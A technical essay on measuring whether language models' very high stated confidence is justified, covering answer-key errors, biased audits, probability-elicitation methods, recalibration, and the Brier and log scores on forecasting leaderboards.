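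Expert reviewers make mistakes too. Two physicists independently reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected answers and disagreed on 22 of them (11%) about whether the model was at fault. Vendrow and colleagues compared their corrections with those of Gema and colleagues on 100 questions that both teams had checked. The corrections differed on one question, where an expert had accidentally replaced a right answer with a wrong one. One case is too few to estimate the error rate reliably, but a rate of 1% would be a hundred times too high for a test of 99.9% confidence.

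### An audit that changed its own finding

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, shows how strongly grading can affect a result about confident mistakes. Six models from different companies answered 41 questions about a synthetic collection of financial and insurance documents. Each question required linking two to five look-ups. In the "clean" condition, the models received only the documents they needed, and in the "buried" condition they had to find them in the full collection. Each model attempted every question three times per condition and had to give an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files it had relied on. Sánchez calls the audit "receipt-based" because it is meant to trace every claim to evidence that an outsider can look up.

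Accuracy ranged from 83% to 89% in the clean condition and from 67% to 81% in the buried one. The models' confidence was much higher than their accuracy. In the clean condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence averaged 99.9, and 85% of its answers were right. In the buried condition, the six models gave 167 wrong answers with a numerical confidence, and 120 of these (72%) had a confidence of 80 or above. A confidence of 80 is far from extreme, but 41 questions are too few to test a stricter cut-off.

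Sánchez then audited the grader, which accepted answers that contained the recorded answer, a listed alternative, or a number close enough to the recorded one. It therefore rejected "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million", dates in another format, and a company's legal name instead of its stock ticker. Loosening the rule only to allow such equivalents changed 46 grades from wrong to right. A looser rule can only change grades in that direction, so this didn't show whether the grader had also accepted wrong answers.

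Sánchez judged a sample of 84 answers, drawn under a plan fixed in advance, without seeing which model had produced each answer or how the grader had scored it. The grader had accepted 25 of them, and all 25 were right. With a sample that small, up to about 13% of all the answers the grader accepted could still have been wrong. The grader had rejected another 34 that an automated re-judging had accepted, and Sánchez found that the re-judging had been too lenient on four of these.

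The audit also found faults in the questions. Two of the 41 were inconsistent with their source documents. Removing them reduced the number of models that were clearly less accurate in the buried condition from four of six to two. The answer key for a third question required a detail that the question hadn't asked for. Only 12 of 36 attempts passed, all by three models that happened to include the detail, so the flaw created a difference between models.

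The share of wrong answers with a confidence of 80 or above fell from 72% to about 50% under the automated re-judging. If the re-judging only cleared errors and added none, it must have cleared roughly 70 or more of the 120 confident ones. This is the pattern we would expect from mistakes in the answer key. The models were highly confident in most of their answers, so most of the correct answers marked wrong were confident ones, while the genuine errors were spread more widely. Because the re-judging was sometimes too lenient, the true share may be somewhat above half. Sánchez concludes that many confident errors remain under every scoring method, but that anyone who quotes either percentage should say which method produced it.

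### Why re-checking only the errors biases the result

When the answer key is doubtful, re-checking only the answers that the grader marked wrong can lower the estimated error rate but can't raise it. The re-check removes false errors but can't find false successes, where the model and the key are both wrong in the same way.

False successes can occur because a model may have learned a mistake from the same textbook as the question's author, or have seen the benchmark and its key in training. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, some models matched the recorded answers at least as often on flawed questions as on sound ones, which they suggest was due to memorisation.

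Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers at 99.9% confidence. That confidence implies ten errors, but the model makes 30. The answer key is wrong on 100 questions. On ten of those the model gives the same wrong answer as the key, and on the other 90 it is right. The tester therefore sees 110 apparent errors, of which 90 are false. If the tester re-checks all 110 perfectly, 20 genuine errors remain, and the model appears to be wrong twice as often as its confidence implies. It is actually wrong three times as often, because the other ten errors are among the 9,890 answers that match the key and were not re-checked.

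Medical researchers face this problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests against an imperfect reference test. In discrepancy analysis, they apply a further test only to patients for whom the first two disagree. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that experts typically advise against discrepancy analysis because its estimates are biased. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* gives it as an example of verification bias, which arises when the truth is known only for an unrepresentative subset of cases.

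The tester can correct for this by also checking a random sample of the agreements. In the example above, a sample of 1,000 agreements would contain one hidden error on average. If the tester finds exactly one, the best estimate is about ten hidden errors in all, which gives the correct total of 30. But the exact interval for one error in 1,000 runs from almost no hidden errors to 55, so the total could be anywhere from 20 to 75. To show that hidden errors add less than 0.1% to the error rate, the tester has to check about 3,000 agreements and find none. For hand-checked questions, auditing the key this way therefore takes about as much work as checking a new test of the same strength.

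Cleaning a benchmark according to one model's failures also gives that model an advantage over others. Ansari and colleagues started with 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions. GPT-5.6 Sol had an answer accepted on 104 of them within five attempts, and reviewers examined only the other 98. They dropped 86 as flawed, which left 116 questions, including those 104. The model's average score rose from 47% on the original set to 79% on the remaining questions. Ansari and colleagues point out that the model often answered the dropped questions correctly but the key contradicted it. Still, any flawed questions among the 104 stayed in.

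A few precautions make an audit more trustworthy:

- Mix the disagreements with the sampled agreements, so that reviewers can't tell which they are looking at.
- Hide the model's identity and confidence, and have reviewers work out their own answer first. In the four benchmarks where Ansari and colleagues reviewed only rejected answers, reviewers saw the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review, either of which could have swayed them.
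- Set the rules for dropping a question before the audit, and drop it for every model.
- If some agreements are more likely to hide errors, such as those where another model gives a different answer, sample them more heavily and weight the results to compensate.

### Four sources of questions

| Source | What it can show in the tail | How many items it yields | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
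| Machine-checkable facts and computations | Whether 99.9% or 99.99% confidence is justified on particular kinds of task | Practically unlimited | Easy questions hide errors on hard ones |
| Events with known chances | Whether a stated probability such as 0.01% is the right number | Practically unlimited | Skill at calculation can pass for good judgement |
| Resolved forecasting questions | Whether extreme confidence about real events is justified | Typically hundreds or thousands, many of them related | The questions that resolve first are unrepresentative |
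| Ordinary benchmarks | Only gross overconfidence | Typically hundreds or thousands per set | Key errors and memorised answers |

Ordinary benchmarks can show that a model is badly overconfident when it claims certainty. Dai and Wang, for example, found a model that was right on only 79% of such answers. But these benchmarks can't distinguish 99% accuracy from 99.9%. If a perfect model were marked wrong on every flawed MMLU question, it would score about 93.5%, and a stated confidence of 99.9% would appear to understate its error rate 65-fold. Memorised answers instead make a model look more reliable than it will be on new questions.

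**Forecasting questions** about events after a model's training have answers the model can't have memorised. But people mostly write questions about uncertain events, so few call for a probability below 1%. Many of those that do are variants of one another, such as whether a share price will pass each of a dozen thresholds, and their outcomes tend to be correlated. Disputed or mistaken resolutions act as errors in the answer key.

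The timing of resolutions can bias the results in a less obvious way. Suppose 10,000 questions ask whether different events will happen within ten years, and each event has a 0.1% chance of happening per year. After a year, about ten of the events will have happened, and those questions resolve as "yes". The others can't resolve as "no" for another nine years. A tester who uses only the resolved questions will find that every event happened, even if the model correctly gave each about a 1% chance. To avoid this, the tester should choose questions with the same closing date and wait until all of them have resolved.

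**Events with known probabilities** avoid the shortage of errors, because the tester can compare the stated probability with the true one instead of waiting for rare outcomes. The chance of rolling five sixes with five fair dice is 1 in 7,776, or about 0.013%. If a model puts it at 0.1%, one question is enough to show that the estimate is nearly eight times too high. Repeating this over many kinds of event shows whether the model can give accurate probabilities for very unlikely events. It doesn't show whether the model assigns lower confidence to answers that are likely to be wrong, since a model could calculate every dice probability correctly and still give false dates with 99.9% confidence.

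Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, ran a test of this kind on 12 models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. They generated about 200,000 short texts that imply a probability and measured the token probabilities of the possible next words. In one text, someone draws blindly from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The chance of red is barely above 50%, but GPT-4o gave the word "red" a probability of 99.7%. Other models were influenced by the order of the options. GPT-4o mini often picked the option mentioned first, whatever the numbers, and Llama 3.1 8B picked the second.

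These token probabilities may differ from the answers the models would have given if asked for the chance of red. A model completing a story has to choose a colour, and it may put nearly all its probability on one word even if it can work out that the colours are equally likely. Lovering and colleagues reduced this problem by instructing the chat models to match their output probabilities to the numbers in the text, but their results are still better evidence about token probabilities than about verbalized confidence.

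Artificial languages extend the method to far smaller probabilities. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, on 1.5 million English sentences and treated its output as a language. Because this model defined the language, they could calculate the exact probability of any sentence, such as about 1 in 36 million for "so what's going to happen?" They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 other sentences.

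The new models gave most of these sentences too low a probability, and the relative error was larger for rarer sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the shortfall, but the improvement eventually levelled off. To find where the missing probability had gone, LeBrun and colleagues scrambled sentences by repeatedly swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing words and word fragments. The models gave badly scrambled sentences too much probability. Models that performed well on average therefore still made errors in both directions on rare events. The design would also work with larger models, but the result doesn't carry over directly to stated confidence in current models, because the models tested were small by today's standards and the probability of a sentence is not the probability that a claim is true.

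Machine-checkable questions come closest to the standard an answer key must meet at 99.9% confidence. A program can generate any number of multiplications, date calculations or database queries and compute the answers. Of the three logic sets that Vendrow and colleagues examined, all generated by programs, two had no flawed questions and the third had nine out of 200. Generated keys still need checking, because one bug can spoil every question built from the same template. Computing each answer with two independently written programs would catch many such bugs.

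The more serious danger with generated questions is that most of them may be trivial, and enough easy questions can make almost any overconfident model pass. Suppose a model gives 99.9% confidence to each of 10,000 answers. Of these, 9,000 are single-digit sums, which it always gets right, and 1,000 are harder problems, which it gets right 99% of the time. It makes ten errors in total, exactly the number expected at 99.9% confidence, so it would appear perfectly calibrated. Yet on the harder problems, where its confidence matters, it is wrong ten times as often as that confidence implies.

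Choosing only questions the model is likely to miss causes the opposite error. Vendrow and colleagues noticed that a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division that was already exact. They generated more problems of this type and found that the model made the mistake 20% of the time when the right answer was a prime number. A test of only such problems would greatly overstate the model's error rate on ordinary arithmetic, but a random sample of arithmetic might contain too few of them to reveal the fault. The tester should therefore match the mix of questions to the work the model will do, and settle the mix before seeing the model's answers. Reporting observed and expected errors separately for each type and difficulty of question keeps correct answers to easy questions from hiding overconfidence on others.

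## Getting probabilities finer than one per cent out of a model

Testers usually ask a model to state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. On that scale, 99 implies one error in a hundred and 100 implies none. A model has to round its confidence to 100 whether its estimated chance of error is one in 250, one in a thousand or one in a million. A test of 99.9% confidence therefore needs another way to get the probability.

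| Method | Smallest non-zero chance of error it can express | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole percentages | 1% | The model's text |
| Decimals, odds or "1 in N" | No fixed limit | The model's text |
| Verbal phrases | Usually several per cent | The model's text and a number for each phrase |
| Token probabilities | From 0.4% to below one in ten million, depending on the number format | Access to log probabilities |
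| Repeated sampling | 1/N with N samples | N runs per question |
| Probes of internal activations | No fixed limit, but the training data rarely support values below 1% | The model's internals and graded answers |

### Percentages, decimals and odds

The simplest change is to allow decimals. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) asks for a probability between 0.0 and 1.0, so the model can write 0.999. However, models tend to use only a few of the available values, even on a coarser scale. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé found in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) that the open model Qwen3-32B gave only eight different values across a standard set of sentiment questions. More than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%, and the highest value was 98%, so it made no extreme predictions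 to test.

Many models have the opposite problem, saturation: they give nearly every answer a value at or near the top of the scale. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the small model Apple lets developers run on its devices. On factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8, but only about 29% of its answers were right. Its AUROC was 0.47, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

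In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave 524 trivia questions to seven models with three to nine billion parameters. On average, 91.7% of the answers with a readable confidence were at 95% or above, although the models were right on only 59% to 76% of the questions. 95% is below the threshold for extreme confidence, but a model that gives nearly every answer the same high number can't distinguish the answers that deserve 99.9% confidence. Cacioli used one short prompt and always took the model's most probable output, so other prompts might produce more varied numbers.

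Training a model to be calibrated doesn't necessarily make it use finer probabilities. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward based on the Brier score. Its ECE fell, but its confidence remained concentrated on a few values and its AUROC didn't improve. They explain that a model trained this way learns only from the confidence values it produces. A model that almost never writes 99.9% therefore gets almost no feedback on when to write it.

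Odds and "1 in N" answers avoid long strings of nines. The tester can ask for the chance that the answer is wrong, and the model can reply "1 in 1,000" or "1 in 50,000". The tester can also ask how many of 100,000 equally well-supported answers would be wrong. These formats have no fixed limit, but a model may still give mostly round numbers. If it uses only powers of ten, rounding alone can put its estimate out by a factor of about three in either direction. Dai and Wang compared only whole-number scales, so their results don't show whether odds would reduce saturation. They found that a 0–20 scale separated right from wrong answers better than a 0–100 scale for every model, even though its steps are five points wide, so a scale with more values doesn't necessarily give more information.

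### Verbal phrases

A tester can also offer a list of phrases, such as "likely" and "almost certain", and convert the model's choice into a number. At extreme confidence levels, the result depends heavily on the conversion. Cacioli's list ended with "almost certain", defined as 90% to 100%, so 91% and 99.99% fell in the same class. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) spaced seven phrases evenly from 0% to 100%, so "very high" confidence counted as 100% and "high" as 83%.

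Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability each of eleven expressions conveyed. No expression on the list lay between "almost certain" and "certain", which the models consistently put at about 100%. They also gave models a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked separately what number that phrase meant. Even for the most consistent model, GPT-5.5, the second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 percentage points, which is more than the 0.9 points between 99% and 99.9%.

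A phrase may be better understood as a range of probabilities. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) represents each phrase as a probability distribution, using a survey of how radiologists interpret such wording. This is closer to how people use the phrases, but it also shows that they are unsuitable here, because a phrase that covers 80% to 100% can't support a claim about one error in a thousand.

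### Token probabilities

A language model produces a score, called a logit, for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and then converts the scores into probabilities. The tester can read the probability of the answer itself, such as "B", or show the model an answer and ask whether it is correct. In the second method, often called P(True), confidence is

P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

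This gives continuous values, but the formula ignores every word except the two chosen. If the model gives "True" a probability of 97% and "False" 0.1%, the formula gives a confidence of 99.9%. If the model also gives "Incorrect" 1%, counting it would lower the confidence to 98.9%, which implies eleven times as many errors. The tester should therefore add up the probabilities of each answer's different spellings and synonyms, and check how much probability is left over.

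Commercial interfaces often return only some of the log probabilities this requires. According to the documentation for OpenAI's Java library, *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*, a token outside the 20 most likely gets a placeholder log probability of −9999. If "False" is one of those tokens, a program that treats the placeholder as a real value will calculate a probability of zero for it and a confidence of exactly 100%. The placeholder means only that "False" is no more likely than the least likely token on the list, which is a useful bound if that token has a probability of 0.01%.

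Some interfaces don't return log probabilities. In mid-2025, Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI models on its cloud service listed log probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Users on OpenAI's developer forum have reported the same restriction for GPT-5 series models, though some got log probabilities from GPT-5.1. Another user also got them from GPT-5.1, but the list came back empty once the user requested output in a fixed format.

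Rounding can also turn probabilities near 1 into exactly 1. Many models run in bfloat16, a compact number format whose largest value below 1 is about 0.9961, so a probability of 99.9% is stored as 1. The more precise float16 format can hold 99.9% but rounds 99.99% to 1, while ordinary 32-bit numbers can represent a gap of less than one in ten million. Small probabilities don't have this problem, because these formats keep roughly the same relative precision as a number approaches zero. Storing the probability of "False" is therefore safer than subtracting the probability of "True" from 1. However, the logits may already have lost precision. In bfloat16, logits between 16 and 32 come in steps of 0.125, and one step changes the odds by 13%.

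Even an exact token probability may measure only how likely the model is to write a particular word, as with GPT-4o and the marbles. The problem may be worse when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Once it has written that the answer must be B, "B" is almost certain to come next, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

Merdjanovska and colleagues ask the model for a two-digit percentage confidence, then average the possible digits in each position, weighted by their token probabilities. Depending on the question set, this increased the number of distinct confidence values from 8–12 to 630–2,227. The finer values made it easier to choose a threshold, so reaching 98% accuracy on the sentiment questions meant rejecting 28.1% of answers instead of 39.7%. Average ECE hardly changed, going from 0.235 to 0.234. The result can't exceed 99, so the method can't produce a confidence of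 99.9%. Adding decimal places to the format would remove that ceiling, but the model would still have to put meaningful probabilities on the extra digits.

### Repeated sampling

The tester can also ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and use the share of runs that give the same answer as the confidence. This method requires only the model's text output, and it can work much better than asking the model to state its confidence. For Apple's model, Pandey and colleagues found that agreement across five samples gave an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on school mathematics, compared with 0.53 and 0.52 for stated confidence.

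Estimating confidence from how often a model repeats the same answer gives poor resolution. If a model gives a different answer one time in a thousand, 100 samples will miss it about 90% of the time, giving a measured confidence of 100%. By the rule of three, a tester who sees 100 identical answers can rule out only disagreement rates above about 3%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the rare answer, the tester needs about 3,000 samples for that one question.

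Repeated samples may not vary in correctness on most questions. When Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled 50 solutions per mathematics question, 61% of the confidence targets they calculated were exactly 0 or 1, because the model had solved those questions every time or never. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Cacioli took ten samples on each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B, another small open model. The model was right all ten times on 963 questions and wrong all ten times on 729. Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the number of samples that match the answer key. A user without the key can only count how many samples match each other, which doesn't reveal a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

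Averaging the percentages from several runs doesn't solve the problem either. Three reports of 100 and one of 99 average 99.75, which looks precise, but the decimals reflect only how often the model gave each whole number.

There are more efficient ways to estimate how often a model produces a particular output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where plain sampling is impractical. One approach multiplies the probabilities of a series of less rare steps, so that five steps with a one-in-ten chance each give one in 100,000. These methods could replace thousands of samples, but they still wouldn't measure how often the model is right.

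### Probes of internal activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on graded answers. It takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. The trained head in the gated automation study is an example.

Probes often find information that is missing from a model's stated confidence. Cacioli tried six probes on Gemma 3 4B, at different layers and text positions. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.84, compared with 0.55 for stated confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) likewise found that activations just before the answer contained more information than either token probabilities or verbal confidence.

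A probe can output a probability as fine as 99.97%, but its highest values are mostly extrapolation. Cacioli's probes learned from 2,000 questions, more than 40% of which the model got wrong. Those errors are enough to show which answers are doubtful in general, but they show much less about whether the safest few hundred answers are wrong once in a hundred times or once in a thousand. Errors in the answer key make the highest values even less reliable, because the probe learns to predict what the key marks as right. Testers also can't build a probe for a model whose activations they can't access, which excludes most commercial models.

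### Zeros, hundreds and missing answers

Whatever the method, a model will report some probabilities as exactly 0% or 100%. Taken literally, 100% implies no errors, so a single wrong answer refutes it. But on a whole-number scale, it may only mean "above 99.5%". If a model gives 2,000 answers at 100% and six are wrong, its accuracy is 99.7%, which is consistent with the second reading but not the first. Whether the model appears well calibrated therefore depends almost entirely on how the tester interprets 100%.

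| Treatment of "100%" | Errors implied | Observed errors divided by implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| Taken literally | 0 | Infinite |
| Replaced with 99.99% | 0.2 | 30 |
| Replaced with 99.9% | 2 | 3 |
| Replaced with 99.75%, the middle of the rounding range | 5 | 1.2 |
| Dropped | None | No result |

Replacing 100% with a slightly lower value also keeps the log score finite, a choice the next section discusses. Dropping the 100% answers is legitimate as a second analysis. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* reports ECE with and without the fully confident predictions, which shows how well calibrated the others are. But if the model usually answers 100%, dropping those answers removes most of the tail. The most informative remedy is to ask about them again on a finer scale. If that isn't possible, the tester should report the result with 100% taken literally and with at least one alternative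 treatment.

Testers can also use the prompt to discourage answers of 0 or 1. *AlphaBet* (2026), a forecasting study, forbids them unless an outcome is impossible or certain. This avoids infinite penalties, but the model may answer 99% where it would have answered 100%. The results then describe the model with that instruction, so the final test and the application should both use it.

Refusals and unreadable replies cause a less visible bias. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* describes a typical procedure, in which a program looks for a number between 0 and 1 and discards any reply without one. If a model replies "99.9%", the program will read 99.9 and discard it as out of range. If the model replies "1 in 1,000", the program will probably read the 1 and record complete certainty. Both mistakes affect extreme probabilities most, because that is where models are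 most likely to use these formats.

Leaving out replies with no readable confidence can bias the measured error rate. Among Cacioli's seven models, the confidence was unreadable for 18.8% of right answers and 10.1% of wrong ones. If the same rates held in the tail, this would make the error rate look about 11% too high. The error rate would look too low if a model refused or gave unreadable replies more often on questions it would have got wrong.

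It is better to let the model decline to answer, and to count those cases separately, than to force a reply. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) uses a forecasting prompt that demands a number in all circumstances and tells the model to give the base rate if it can't answer. This produces a number for every question, but the tester can no longer tell whether 0.1% is a considered forecast or a fallback.

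The tester can then calculate how much replies with unreadable confidences could change the result. Suppose 3,000 answers have a confidence of 99.9% and contain no errors, while the confidence of another 40 can't be read and two of those are wrong. In the worst case, both wrong answers had a confidence of 99.9%, and the upper bound on the error rate at that level rises from 0.10% to about 0.21%. If that would change the conclusion, someone should read the 40 replies by hand.

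### Checks to run before scoring

The tester should first make sure that the model's number can be interpreted in only one way. If a model answers "no" to a forecasting question and adds "confidence: 99%", the 99% could be the probability that the event won't happen or the probability that it will. The confidence numbers in KalshiBench, a forecasting benchmark discussed later, are ambiguous in this way. If the scoring program misreads a 0.1% forecast as 99.9% once in a thousand answers, the apparent number of errors at 99.9% confidence will double. A good prompt states the proposition in full, for example "the probability that the event happens by 31 December".

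Models sometimes reverse the probability scale even when the instructions are clear. In early trials, Petridis and colleagues noticed that models sometimes treated higher numbers as less likely, so they stated the direction of the scale. Even then, GPT-5.4 nano once gave 90% when asked to explain its number for "impossible". A few questions with obvious answers, some nearly certain and some nearly impossible, will show how often a model reverses the scale.

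Another check is to ask for the probability of an event and, in a separate conversation, for the probability that it won't happen. The two should add up to 100%, but a sum close to 100% can hide a large disagreement about a rare event. If a model gives an event a 0.1% chance and its negation a 99% chance, the total is 99.1%, but the second answer implies a 1% chance of the event, ten times the first. It is better to compare the two implied probabilities of the event directly, or to use log odds.

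Rewording the question and changing the scale show whether a model's stated probability depends on the format. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied whether the prompt asked for a "probability" or a "confidence", and whether the scale ran from 0 to 1, 0 to 10 or 0% to 100%. Verbalized confidence was not very robust to these changes, though larger models were more consistent. An unusual scale can also cause errors. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's replies fell clearly outside that range. A fairer test for extreme probabilities would compare two familiar formats, such as "99.9%" and "1 in 1,000". If the error rates they imply often differ by a factor of ten, the test can't support a general conclusion about 99.9% confidence.

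A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer is presented as its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six open models a question and a proposed answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Confidence was higher when it appeared as the model's own, by an average of 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for stated percentages and 26.8 for verbal phrases.

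Presenting the answer as the user's, which is easy to do, also improved calibration by reducing overconfidence. But the models judged all four options of each multiple-choice question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and almost any reduction in confidence would have helped. If a model judges answers it has chosen itself, most of which may be right, the same reduction could make it underconfident. A tester should choose one presentation in advance and use it throughout.

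Cacioli recommends screening a model's confidence before any calibration analysis. The screen rejects a model if it uses fewer than three distinct confidence values, or if its confidence is on the same side of 50% for more than 95% of its answers. The first rule is sensible, but the second is unsuitable for extreme confidence, because it would reject a calibrated model that was 99.9% sure of every answer and right 99.9% of the time. A more useful check for the tail is how many distinct values the model uses above 99% and how many answers have each value.

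### Recalibration

If a model's confidence passes these checks but is too high, the tester can correct it using graded answers that are not part of the final test. The two usual methods are temperature scaling and isotonic regression.

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a single number T before converting them into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as dividing the log odds by T. A value above 1 lowers the model's confidence. For example, T = 1.5 turns 99.9% into 99.0%. Kumaran and colleagues chose T by minimising ECE on 1,000 questions, then applied it to another 1,000.

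Temperature scaling fits only one number, T, so it works with little data, but the fit depends mainly on ordinary confidence levels, where most of the errors are. Small changes in T have large effects in the tail. Suppose the data can't distinguish T = 1.25 from T = 1.5. A stated 90% becomes 85% with the first value and 81% with the second, a modest difference. A stated 99.9% becomes 99.6% or 99.0%, so the implied error rate differs by a factor of two and a half. Choosing T to minimise ECE makes this worse, because ECE barely responds to errors in the tail. A stated confidence of exactly 100% doesn't change, because its log odds are infinite.

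Isotonic regression assumes only that higher original confidence must never lead to lower corrected confidence. It sorts the answers by confidence and groups neighbours until accuracy never falls from one group to the next. Each group's accuracy becomes the new confidence for the answers in it.

Isotonic regression can produce false certainty at the top of the scale. Suppose the 150 most confident answers in the calibration set are all correct and the next one is wrong. Isotonic regression will assign exactly 100% to those 150 and to any future answer with equally high confidence. But 150 answers without an error are compatible with an error rate of 2%, and even that bound is too optimistic, because the position of the first error determined where the group ended. If one of the 150 had been wrong, the corrected value could have fallen to about 99.3%.

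The shortage of errors affects recalibration as much as testing, because the top of the curve may be fitted to only one or two errors, or none. Mistakes in the answer key also limit recalibration. If 1% of the key's answers are wrong, the fitted curve will tend to level off near 99%, however reliable the model is.

Recalibration also can't distinguish between answers that the model gave the same confidence. Any corrected confidence above 99% needs its own test on new questions, with as many answers as a test of an uncorrected confidence would need.

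## Choosing between the Brier score and the log score

The Brier score and the log score are both proper, but they penalize wrong probabilities differently. At ordinary confidence levels, they penalize broadly the same mistakes heavily, but at extreme levels the weight they give a mistake can differ by a factor of a hundred.

### The cost of a wrong probability

Suppose an answer is right with probability t, and the model says p. The expected Brier score is

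t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)p² = (p − t)² + t(1 − t)

The term t(1 − t) remains even if the model states the true probability, because no one can tell in advance which answers will be wrong. Misstating the probability therefore adds (p − t)², the squared difference between the stated and true probabilities, to the expected Brier score.

The expected log score is −t ln p − (1 − t) ln(1 − p). Subtracting the score the model would have got by stating t leaves

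t ln(t/p) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − p))

The expected increase in the log score penalty from misstating a probability is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a model assigns 99.9% to an event whose true probability is 99%, the divergence is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) = −0.0090 + 0.0230 = 0.014. The expected increase in the Brier penalty for the same error is 0.009² = 0.000081.

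| Stated | True | Brier cost | Log cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.0081 | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 |

Under the Brier score, the penalty for overstating 99% as 99.9% is less than 1/120 of the penalty for saying 60% about a coin toss. Under the log score, it is about two-thirds as large. In the last three rows, the stated error rate is a tenth of the true one. With each extra nine, the Brier penalty for that mistake falls by a factor of 100 and the log penalty by a factor of 10. Actual errors also become ten times rarer, so the log penalty per error stays at about 1.4.

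*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) proves that the Brier score penalizes overstating a probability and understating it by the same amount equally, while the log score penalizes overconfidence more. If the true probability is 99%, forecasts of 99.9% and 98.1% each add 0.000081 to the expected Brier penalty, but they add 0.014 and 0.0026, respectively, to the expected log penalty. The spherical score, another proper rule, penalizes overconfidence less than underconfidence.

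The log score penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence when the two errors are equal in percentage points, as in Machete's comparison. The result reverses when the forecasts misstate the error rate by equal ratios. If the true probability is 99%, a forecast of 90% overstates the error rate tenfold and incurs a log-score penalty of 0.071, five times the penalty for a forecast of 99.9%, which understates it tenfold.

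### The size of the gaps on a leaderboard

ForecastBench compares AI forecasts of real events with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In early 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the superforecasters' lead over the best AI systems at 0.017 Brier points, which they equated with about a year of model progress. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and the best AI systems 0.103 (lower is better), according to Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. If a system said 99.9% on every question when the true probability was 99%, its expected Brier score would be worse by 0.000081, less than a two-hundredth of that lead.

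Superforecasters' lead over AI models has since shrunk or disappeared. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the top system, from the company Cassi AI, a test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, and the Institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from them becomes less reliable with time. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and with little updating, which isn't how they normally forecast.

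*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) gives more recent figures for ForecastBench's market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. On 11 August 2026, superforecasters beat the market price by 0.0173 Brier points, and Cassi beat it by 0.0220. The 0.0047 difference between them is within the margin of error, yet it is nearly 60 times the Brier penalty for the 99.9% mistake. Results are also close on the forecasting site Metaculus, which uses a different points scale. Ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots there by 0.26 points per question in the summer of 2026, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935, so the difference is no evidence that the professionals were better.

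Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. A system could misjudge the rarest of these events by a factor of ten without visibly changing its ranking.

ForecastBench now ranks systems by the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). In early 2026, superforecasters scored 70.6 and the best AI systems scored 67.9. The index is easier to read than the Brier score, but it produces the same ranking, so it is no better at separating forecasters at extreme probabilities. Kučinskas and colleagues call it strictly proper because it preserves the ranking, but a reader of their post pointed out that this doesn't follow. On a single question, a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect an index of 58 if she reports 70% and 70 if she claims certainty. This incentive to exaggerate almost disappears when the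 index covers hundreds of questions.

### When "impossible" gets the better score

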